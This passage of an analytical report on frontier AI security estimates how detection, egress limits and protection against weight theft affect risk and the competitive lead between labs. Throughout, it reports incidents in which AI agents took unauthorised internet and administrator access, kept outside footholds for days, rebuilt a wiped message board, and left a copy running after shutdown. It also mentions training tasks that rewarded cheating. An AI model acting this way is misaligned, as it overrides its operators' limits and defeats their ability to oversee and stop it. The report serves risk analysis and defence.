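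These results are from models more than a year old. The agents in the July incident kept access to outside machines for days, which suggests that newer models have improved at one of the later steps. However, they did not install copies of themselves there, and the models kept running on OpenAI's computers. The tests also do not measure how hard a rogue internal deployment would be, since a model would not need to deceive a bank or rent machines to set one up.

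### What to measure

Four measurements would tell a developer most of what it needs to know about its internal controls.

Time to detection should run from the first unapproved action until someone with authority understands what is happening. The choice of end point greatly affects the result. At OpenAI, 54 days passed between the agents' first unauthorised internet access and the alert that led staff to stop the tests, although an alarm went off within about a day of the agents gaining administrator rights in June.

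A company can calculate this time only for incidents it has found, so it has to stage some to learn how many it misses. Staff could start harmless unapproved jobs at unannounced times and record how many the responders find, and how soon. Even if responders find all 30 staged jobs, their true miss rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A real culprit may also be better at hiding than the staff who set the test.

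How quickly a company can shut down its models depends partly on how well it keeps track of them. OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the July alert, but didn't finish shutting down the family of models until 23 July, and found the leftover version six days later. A model missing from the inventory can therefore prolong an incident after the company has decided to end it.

A record of unexplained compute would help find a workload like the one at Fireworks. It would probably have revealed little at OpenAI, because the agents were running inside approved tests, which explained their chip-hours.

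Finally, a developer should know what share of its agents have the same permissions as an employee. A small share can still be many agents. If a company with 2,000 employees runs 10,000 agents and gives 5 per cent of them an employee's access, it has added 500 insiders. It also makes sense to count how many hours these agents run, since one that runs day and night has more opportunity to misuse its access than one that runs for ten minutes.

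The share of agent activity that monitoring covers is useful alongside these figures, but an average can mislead. OpenAI was monitoring most of its internal coding agents when the July tests ran without any such monitoring. A company with 94 per cent coverage is still poorly protected if the unmonitored 6 per cent includes its hacking tests. Companies should report coverage separately for each kind of work, starting with the most dangerous.

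### What a delay is worth

The dates of the July incident give an idea of how long a delay has to be. Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they first got in, so a control that held them up for three days would have made a real difference there. At OpenAI, the alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents returned to the internet. If they had started copying a model's weights on 8 July (there is no evidence that they tried), an egress limit that made the transfer take ten days would have let them finish one day before the alert. If the transfer had taken 100 days, OpenAI would have had nearly three months after the alert to stop it.

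Better detection can reduce the risk of theft as much as a longer delay. In the earlier example with a 1 per cent daily chance of discovery, stretching a theft from 10 days to 100 cut the thief's chance of success from about 90 per cent to 37 per cent. Raising the daily chance of discovery to 10 per cent would cut the chance of success for a 10-day theft to about 35 per cent.

Delaying an intruder may help even if nobody is looking for one, because routine maintenance can undo the intruder's work by chance. OpenAI accidentally wiped the agents' message board when it rebuilt the failed service in early July, but the agents had a new one by 8 July, so this gained OpenAI only a few days.

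A rogue internal deployment may have no single moment when the escape is complete, because the copies can do useful work for themselves from the first hour and get more done each day. Sixty copies on 480 chips would use about 127,000 chip-hours in 11 days. A developer limits this harm mainly by finding the copies sooner, though controls that slow their access to more chips and data also help.

A delay of a few days is very useful to a company that can stop its agents within an hour of an alert, which is roughly what OpenAI's new rules aim for. A company that relies on people occasionally reading logs needs a delay of weeks. If nobody is checking, or the people checking lack the authority to act, even a delay of months may be almost useless.

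## Estimating how long protection delays a rival

When the thief works for a competitor, a developer has to estimate how large its lead would be if the protection held, and how much of that lead a successful theft would erase. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would require knowing how the rival would have progressed had the theft turned out differently. The known thefts are a starting point, though most involved documents and messages, and very few involved models.

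### What thieves have taken

RAND counted two leaks of model weights, and in both cases the company had already sent the weights to outsiders. Meta had sent them to approved researchers, and Mistral had sent them to early customers. There is no publicly known theft of weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which keep the weights of their best models secret.

Google did lose a great deal of other material. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account for nearly a year from May 2022. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, they covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. At the trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages. The files would help someone build a system for training models, but they did not contain a model.

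A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding "knew or intended" at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The trade-secret counts stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

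The Indian Express reports that an outsider broke into OpenAI in 2023 and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI says the hacker reached only the channels open to the whole company on Slack, its internal messaging service. Both accounts may be true, because OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a site for storing code.

In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to get into OpenAI employees' accounts. According to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, they exploited a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public discussion forum and collected login tokens that also worked on ChatGPT. Through an employee's ChatGPT account, they could read OpenAI's main code repository. People familiar with the repository told reporters that it holds many of the company's algorithmic secrets, though probably no weights.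 OpenAI says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere and that its review found only "limited reads". The researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026).

In October another security firm, Cathedral, claimed to have broken into Anthropic. Its staff had tried for a few days and failed, but its AI agents then got in through other companies' business software in under 12 hours. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, among other things. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the firm had not reached source code or weights.

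The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says its own monitoring had flagged some of the activity, and that Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Cathedral sells AI-based security to the US government, so an alarming report helps it advertise. Alex Stamos, a security specialist who reviewed the findings for the Washington Post, thought Cathedral had found something big and Anthropic could have done much better.

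Also in October, prosecutors charged the OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan, who allegedly planted a recording device in the company's offices. The complaint does not allege spying, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, but prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for an AI venture. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that staff found the recorder on 30 September, about two days after someone had installed it. OpenAI had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. His lawyer calls the allegations out of character. A judge ordered him held without bail on 19 October, and prosecutors said more charges might follow.

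The three incidents of 2026 strongly support Infobae's conclusion that the companies protect their offices only as well as any other business does. Infobae also concludes that they guard their models very closely, but the incidents are weak evidence for this because none was a serious attempt to steal the weights. A microphone in a conference room cannot record a model's weights, and Hacktron's researchers say they stopped when they realised they could reach sensitive data.

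Claims that foreign spies are already inside the companies remain unproven. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in a podcast that he was "90% sure" there were Chinese spies at both, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He may have seen things that outsiders have not, but he named no spy and no incident. A security consultant told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, that catching one person means "half a dozen" more are out there. He gave no basis for the number, and his firm is paid to assess such threats.

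### A formula for the expected lag

Suppose a rival is *L* months behind the leader. If it steals the leader's weights, its lag falls to *m* months, which is roughly the time it needs to get the stolen model working. Let *h* be the monthly rate of theft, so that *h* = 0.1 means a chance of about 10 per cent each month. The probability that no theft has happened after *t* months is e^(−*ht*), and the expected lag at that point is

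expected lag = *L* × e^(−*ht*) + *m* × (1 − e^(−*ht*))

(In the earlier formula for the net lead, *t* was the time to a successful theft. Here it is just the number of months that have passed.)

All the inputs in this example are invented. A rival is nine months behind, and a theft would cut its lag to one month. After a year, its expected lag is about 3.4 months if *h* is 0.1 and 7.3 months if *h* is 0.02, so cutting the rate of theft to a fifth adds almost four months to the lag. The last column of the table is for a rival that is short of chips and would still be five months behind with the stolen weights.

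| Monthly rate *h* | Chance of theft within a year | Expected lag if *m* = 1 | Expected lag if *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91% | 1.7 months | 5.4 months |
| 0.1 | 70% | 3.4 months | 6.2 months |
| 0.05 | 45% | 5.4 months | 7.2 months |
| 0.02 | 21% | 7.3 months | 8.1 months |
| 0.004 | 5% | 8.6 months | 8.8 months |

The averages can mislead. At *h* = 0.1, the average of 3.4 months combines a 70 per cent chance that the rival is one month behind with a 30 per cent chance that it is nine months behind. A developer planning its safety work should consider both cases, since a plan that needs three months would fail in the more likely one.

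The public record puts only a loose limit on *h*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each went 48 months, from December 2022 to November 2026, without a publicly known theft of weights, a total of 144 company-months. If every theft became public, a monthly rate above about 0.02 would have produced at least one with 95 per cent probability. But RAND's experts noted that ambitious state operations rarely become public. If only one theft in five became public, the limit would rise to about 0.1. The record is therefore compatible with both rates in the example, and choosing one over the other changes the estimated delay by four months.

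Past rates are also a poor guide because attackers' tools improve suddenly. On 23 July, Hacktron's researchers asked a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to write an attack on the forum software, and it failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Claude had a working attack. OpenAI's *h* for this kind of intrusion presumably rose overnight, although its defences had not changed.

The formula also leaves out the ageing of a stolen copy. The leader goes on improving its models, so a rival that only runs what it stole falls behind by another month every month, until its own programme overtakes the copy. If the rival can steal again at the same rate *h*, and learns nothing from the copies, its expected lag settles at

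expected lag = *m* + (1 − e^(−*h*(*L* − *m*))) / *h*

With *L* = 9 and *m* = 1, the lag settles after eight months, at about 6.5 months for *h* = 0.1 and 8.4 months for *h* = 0.02. The better protection therefore adds about two months, half the earlier figure. A real rival's lag would probably fall between the results of the two formulas, because the rival could train the stolen model further or use it to speed up its own research. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the first formula will be more accurate.

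A shortage of chips also makes theft less valuable, because a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of the stolen model, and the theft does not help it get the computing power to train the next one. In the table, raising *m* from one month to five halves the benefit of cutting *h* from 0.1 to 0.02. How much a shortage raises *m* depends on what the rival wants the model for. Analysing intercepted messages or writing attack code may need only a few copies, while serving millions of customers needs many.

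Finally, *L* can change. If leaks of anything other than the weights shorten the rival's lag by a month, the leader loses e^(−*ht*) of a month of expected lead. After a year, that loss is 0.79 months when *h* is 0.02 but only 0.30 months when *h* is 0.1. These leaks therefore reduce a developer's expected lead more when its weights are better protected.

### Algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain algorithmic insights, in nine categories. Experts rated spying through people, and exploiting other weaknesses in staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An employee may reveal an insight at a conference without realising it.

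The companies are aware of this. Mint describes training sessions in which OpenAI warns staff about a friendly stranger at a playground who turns out to be a spy, and tells them to wipe whiteboards in case the cleaners are spying. This advice probably helps against eavesdroppers, but it does nothing to stop employees from taking what they know to a new employer, and people in this industry change employers often.

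Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which means giving each person and system only the knowledge they need. Their two lowest levels mostly extend ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information, a programme to detect insider threats, and separate network zones. The fourth and fifth, for defending against capable states, would restrict remote work, travel and conversation.

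OpenAI's main code repository has been set up the opposite way. The Indian Express reports that anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have put thieves off, but an AI agent can now search it for them. OpenAI says it has restricted access to sensitive work.

A company can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second because it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. In the formula, such a company has a low *h* and an *L* that may be shrinking. But protecting insights requires protecting the weights too, because a thief who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

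The rate at which methods improve can be used to roughly convert insights into time. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that obtained everything the leader had learned in the past eight months could therefore train an equally good model with half the computing power it would otherwise need. Chips matter too, because a rival with the leader's methods but half its computing power would have to wait about eight months for methods to improve enough to make up the difference. Both calculations apply an average rate to particular cases, and a single insight may be worth much more or much less.

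### Distillation

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bought premium accounts in bulk and used grey-market resellers to hide where the requests came from. Moonshot is said to have used large amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

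The agencies claim that distillation is core to these companies' strategy and makes their development times "significantly shorter", but they give no figure in months. A list of models and tokens is not enough to calculate one, because it does not show how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation. Some details are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first version of R1, so GPT-5's answers could have gone only into later versions.

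A rival cannot start distilling a model until it has access to the model. It then has to collect the model's answers, train its own model on them and test the result. The leader's head start is at least as long as this work takes, plus any time the leader used the model internally before releasing it. A model that is never released is safe from distillation unless someone gets access from inside the company.

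For released models, the agencies recommend looking for accounts that run day and night and for new subscriptions that reach their maximum use immediately. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that developers can give suspected copiers shallower reasoning or quietly switch them to a weaker model. This makes the copied data less useful, but honest customers who are wrongly suspected also get worse answers. The copying campaigns already include quality checks meant to detect this.

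### Published research and open models

Much of what a rival needs was never secret. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, in 2017. A method that a company keeps secret may not stay secret for long if others can see that it works. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with the weights and a paper on how it was trained. Distillation may have helped DeepSeek, if the American agencies are right, but every other developer could then read the paper.

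Open models, whose weights anyone can download, limit how far behind a rival can be, because a company with enough chips can start from the best one. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average, according to an index that combines many tests. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The two figures cover different sets of models, since some of the strongest open models in that period were American. Both compare models that the public can use, so they understate the lead of a company using a better model internally.

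The lag of open models matters a great deal for the value of protecting weights. If *L* is nine months, cutting *h* from 0.1 to 0.02 adds 3.9 months to the expected lag after a year. If *L* is only three months, the same improvement adds one month. A developer would then get little time for its money, at least as far as competitors are concerned. (It would still have reason to fear the model's own escape.)

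Adding up the months lost to each kind of leak would be wrong because the leaks overlap. Some open models were trained on the outputs of closed ones, a process called distillation, so stopping distillation might slow open models too. A published paper may also describe a technique that a spy has already passed on. If a rival could easily have learned the technique from the paper, stopping the spy gains no time.

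### The comparison with Soviet atomic espionage

The best-documented case of a rival stealing a decisive technology is the Soviet Union's theft of American atomic secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first American test. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, passed on information about the same design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of that design.

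Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme are modest. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put it at 18 months or more. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence. Consistent with this, Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in 1951. Espionage therefore cut the Soviet lag behind the United States from perhaps six years to four, a reduction of about a third, compared with eight ninths in the invented example above.

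A shortage of material explains much of the difference. The Soviet Union had to find uranium and build an industry to turn it into plutonium, and its first production reactor started only in June 1948, three years after Fuchs delivered the design. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the project, also distrusted the intelligence and used it to check his scientists' work, so they still had to do much of the work themselves.

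A rival that has the weights but few chips is in a similar position, and this is the most useful part of the comparison. The two cases differ in other ways. Fuchs handed over a description, whereas stolen weights are the finished product, and a thief can test them the same day. The major AI companies already have data centres and can rent more computing power, while nobody could rent a plutonium reactor. These differences make stolen weights more valuable than the atomic case suggests. But weights lose their value faster than a bomb design does. A bomb of the 1945 design was still a formidable weapon in 1949, while a four-year-old AI model is of little use to a company competing with the latest ones.

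The case also shows how long a theft can stay hidden. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, four and a half years after he handed over the design. If thefts of AI weights took as long to become public, none from the past four years would be known yet. The lack of known thefts is therefore not proof of a low *h*.

### Forecasts of theft

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the boldest forecasts in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that without much better security, American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for advanced AI to China within 12 to 24 months. In 2023, while still at OpenAI, he had written an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which he shared with board members after that year's break-in.

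That period ended in June 2026. Chinese companies gained a good deal from the distillation campaigns, but they did so by using models' answers, and Aschenbrenner was mainly concerned about the theft of methods. The break-ins and the Google case show that outsiders and employees could get at such material. No public evidence shows that China obtained a decisive breakthrough this way. Aschenbrenner may have been wrong, or the theft may not have come to light.

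*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is more specific about weights. In it, China steals the best model of a fictional American company in February 2027. In the accompanying security forecast, the thieves use employees' administrator credentials to take about 100 gigabytes from each of 25 servers, and they have all 2.5 terabytes in under two hours.

As of late November 2026, the date has not arrived, so it is too early to check the forecast. Some of its assumptions have held up well. Hacktron got into OpenAI's code with employees' login tokens, and security at the companies' offices is about as weak as the scenario requires. The two-hour transfer looks less certain. With a single egress limit of 100 gigabytes a day for all 25 servers, the same theft would take 25 days, or two and a half if the thieves first compressed the weights tenfold. Anthropic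 announced its egress limits a month after the scenario appeared but has not published the cap, so it is unclear which of these times is closer.

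## Counting what protection costs the developer

The earlier formula for the net lead used an invented value of two months for *s*, the developer's own slowdown from security. Nobody knows the real value, but the companies' responses to the incidents of 2026 give some idea of it.

### Where the time goes

Much of the loss comes from waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that an experiment takes a researcher 12 working hours. If each experiment also needs a four-hour approval, the researcher completes a quarter fewer experiments, unless other work fills the gap. An AI agent that finishes an experiment in one hour would lose four fifths of its output to the same wait. Human approvals therefore slow research more as AI does more of it, unless people approve experiments in groups.

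On an isolated network, researchers can't download a program or data set whenever they need one. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires all outside data to be held in a separate area until an automatic check and a person have cleared it. It also confines each protected store of weights to one building, and any transfer above the store's outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted drives. This is a serious obstacle to training one model across several sites, which need to exchange corrections to the weights throughout the run. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that drives could carry the corrections between sites once a day, but accept that such training may prove infeasible.

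Screening slows hiring. For the two most sensitive tiers of staff, the draft requires interviews with candidates and their referees, as well as restrictions that continue after employees leave. A researcher with several job offers may prefer a company that asks for less. Dividing knowledge between teams also leaves people with fewer colleagues to consult, and they may repeat experiments that have already failed elsewhere in the company.

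Strict security may hinder safety research more than other research, because it limits access to the most capable model. Much safety research involves testing that model, looking for ways around its monitors or studying its internal workings. A company can partly make up for this by giving safety researchers priority. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company is moving safety work to its new, more secure environments first.

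### The dispute at OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees were complaining about security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to a Reuters report of November 2026 carried by The Indian Express. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had raised their concerns with top managers and the board. Some staff came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense.

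Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that, months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees warned executives by email that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees say no extra precautions followed.

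OpenAI told Reuters it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said its recent actions show its security programme "doing its job". It also said it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Three of Reuters' sources said it had not done so before.

This reply doesn't settle whether managers put speed first. Most of the critics are anonymous, and those whose advice OpenAI rejected are not neutral. But the New York Times reporters saw the emails, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from tests without the monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere.

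### Staff moves and pauses

Anthropic began moving staff to security in early April 2026, before the summer's incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), about 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to help, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. One of Reuters' sources said that a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers moved to security in August.

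OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a "code red" in which more than 250 people looked for weaknesses in the company's systems. The work took precedence over everything except critical business operations. AI agents wrote all the repairs, and engineers undid only about one in 190. If other developers get similar results, security may need fewer engineers in future, though OpenAI sells the tools and has an interest in making them look good. On 3 November the company announced plans for another sprint, in a post reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026).

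Both companies also paused parts of their training and testing:

| Company | What it paused | Duration in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | About a month, from April |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
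| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks; some still on hold on 31 August |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models by outside partners | From the summer's incidents until some time in August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |

Some of this time had benefits beyond security. During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in over a tenth of its training tasks, including some that rewarded cheating, and fixed the tasks before using them again.

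OpenAI paused advanced AI training in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that agents then tested the company's new defences and found several ways out, which OpenAI closed before resuming. Models now train without live internet access. SL5 would also require physically disconnecting the network, which Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) notes OpenAI has not done.

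### How large the slowdown is

No leading developer has published an estimate of how much security slows its research overall. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases" but gives no figure.

The closest thing to a measurement is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). On 7 August the company restricted Astra, its next flagship model, to more secure research environments. OpenAI compared how many chips it assigned to reinforcement learning before and after. Within a week, the allocation to Astra-class models had fallen by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models had risen by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been assigned about a quarter of the chips, and that the total allocation fell by only about 2 per cent.

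The number of chips in use is a poor measure of progress, because experiments on an older model may be less valuable. About 13 per cent of all the chips moved from Astra to other models. If their new work was worth as much as the old, the restriction reduced that week's output by about 2 per cent. If it was worth nothing, the loss was about 15 per cent. Neither figure includes the time researchers spent adapting. The comparison also starts from a low point, because OpenAI's emergency restrictions of 20 July had already sharply reduced this kind of training.

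Monitoring also uses chips. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference computing it covers. If monitored inference took up 30 per cent of a company's research computing (an invented share), monitoring would need another 6 per cent of that computing.

OpenAI's two completed pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7 per cent of a year. The actual loss could be smaller, because other research continued during the pauses, or larger, because many restrictions remained afterwards. A 10 per cent slowdown is therefore a reasonable guess for the kind of security that companies adopted in 2026, though SL5 could slow them considerably more.

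### When the cost cancels the gain

In the earlier example, better protection raised a rival's expected lag after a year from 3.4 months to 7.3, a gain of 3.9 months. If the same protection slows the leader by 10 per cent for that year, the leader loses 1.2 months, and its lead grows by only 2.7 months. In general,

change in net lead = *G* − *r* × *t*

where *G* is the gain from preventing theft, *r* is the share of its speed that the leader loses, and *t* is the number of months. The gain vanishes when *r* = *G* / *t*. Here that is 3.9 / 12, or about 32 per cent.

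The margin is much smaller under the other assumptions from the previous section:

| Rival | Gain before slowdown | Change in lead at 10% slowdown | Slowdown that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months behind; a theft leaves it one month behind | 3.9 months | +2.7 months | 32% |
| The same, but it only runs stolen copies, which age | 1.9 months | +0.7 months | 16% |
| Short of chips; a theft leaves it five months behind | 1.9 months | +0.7 months | 16% |
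| Only three months behind, thanks to open models | 1.0 month | −0.2 months | 8% |

The length of time matters too. The slowdown costs the leader another 1.2 months every year, while preventing a theft can never save more than the eight months that the theft would erase. In the first row of the table, the net gain falls from 2.7 months after one year to 1.8 after two, and almost disappears after three. A developer concerned only with its lead should therefore have strong protection ready but keep the most disruptive measures for the period when theft would do the most damage. (A developer worried about its own model may need them for longer.)

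The calculation assumes that the rival's speed does not depend on the leader's. A rival that relies on distillation has less to copy when the leader slows down, so the leader would lose somewhat less than 1.2 months a year to it.

### Why SL5 takes years to prepare

Some of the hardware for SL5 does not exist. In 2024 RAND called for developing sealed devices like those that guard encryption keys, but with an interface designed for machine learning. Thiergart and colleagues point out that current AI chips also lack protection against composition attacks, in which someone combines several permitted operations to get data out.

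Outside software is another obstacle. RAND's list for SL5 allows it only from extremely reliable suppliers, but AI researchers use many packages, some maintained by volunteers. A company could write its own replacements, but new programs with few users tend to contain undiscovered flaws. Popular software has such flaws too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI found one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, while testing its defences. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version.

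Preparing early disrupts research less because work can continue in the old environment while engineers build the new one. After an incident, the company may have to shut down the old environment first. On 20 July OpenAI stopped the service that its training depended on, restored a restricted version, and then had to check each type of work separately. Four weeks later, much of the work on Astra was still waiting for a secure environment. But early preparation helps only against dangers the company has anticipated. Anthropic started in April and still had to pause hacking tests in the summer because it had given too little attention to tests run by outside partners.

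Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes that the US government lead the preparation over two to three years. (Sella Nevo also worked on RAND's report on model weights.) The White House would coordinate the agencies in five areas:

- For software, the NSA and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, would give companies better methods for finding flaws in their code. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop tools to rewrite insecure programs and to prove mathematically that software behaves as intended.
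- For hardware, the government would share technology that protects chips from tampering, fund new designs, and trace where components come from.
- For staff, CISA would develop screening procedures. These might require changes to employment law, for which nuclear regulation offers a precedent.
- For buildings, agencies would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot data centres that only run finished models. Full-scale centres would follow, owned by the government and operated with private partners.
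- For operations, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack the systems in exercises every three months, and intelligence agencies would warn companies about threats.

Nevo estimates that the full-scale data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and gives no total for the other work. At the earlier figure of about $38 billion per gigawatt, that sum might pay for one or two large sites. Two to three years also looks optimistic if the study, pilots and construction have to follow one another.

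Nevo argues that this programme would not in itself slow AI progress, because companies would not have to use the tools straight away. This is largely right, since a secure building does not slow researchers down until they move in. But the programme would compete with AI companies for security engineers and chip designers.

### Why a company hesitates to go first

A company that pays for security receives only part of the benefit. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in an AI system for use in a future war. The damage to the country could be enormous, but the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Competitors that spend less on security can also move ahead. Nolan (2026) observes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that a company that slows down too much risks losing customers to a rival with a more capable model.

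The worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose two equally advanced American companies, A and B, each face a monthly theft rate of 0.1, and a foreign rival can make equal use of either company's model. The rival then has two chances to steal, so the rates add up. Protection cuts a company's rate to 0.02 and slows it by 10 per cent. After a year, the expected leads over the foreign rival are:

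| Who adopts the protection | Combined monthly rate of theft | A's lead | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 1.7 months | 1.7 months |
| Only A | 0.12 | 1.7 months | 2.9 months |
| Both | 0.04 | 4.8 months | 4.8 months |

If A acts alone, its slowdown cancels its whole gain, and it falls 1.2 months behind B. The country still benefits, because B now has a longer lead over the foreign rival without slowing down. B would extend that lead further by adopting the protection too, but it would lose its advantage over A, which may matter more to a company competing for the same customers.

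Anthropic used a similar argument when it weakened its promise to pause development, citing a "collective action problem", according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. A government could pay part of the cost to make going first easier, or require both companies to adopt the protection at the same time. In the example, each would then gain about three months over the foreign rival, and neither would fall behind the other.

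## Working out what a longer lead does to risk

A developer that protects its model well can gain months over its rivals, even after allowing for how much the security slows its own work. Those months make a disaster less likely only if developers take more care when they are further ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple mathematical model of how much care developers choose to take, and later researchers have extended it.

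### The race model

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and only the first one matters. The race works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which it cannot change.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Precautions therefore cost speed.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
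5. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely.

The number *e* measures the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*. The follower would then win, with a payoff of about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*) × *s*, because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and is then worth 1 − *e* to the follower. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

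*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D* / *e*

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of *D* / *e*, or 1 if *D* is larger than *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without the algebra. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it as a special case of a more general model.

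With *e* = 0.8 and a lead of *D* = 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.25, so the probability of disaster is 75 per cent. The follower could win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.05, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win is worth 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to it. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a level of almost 0.3, which is much better for it than the 0.1 it would get by conceding. With a lead of 0.4, the leader can choose 0.5 without the follower overtaking it, and the probability of disaster falls to 50 per cent.

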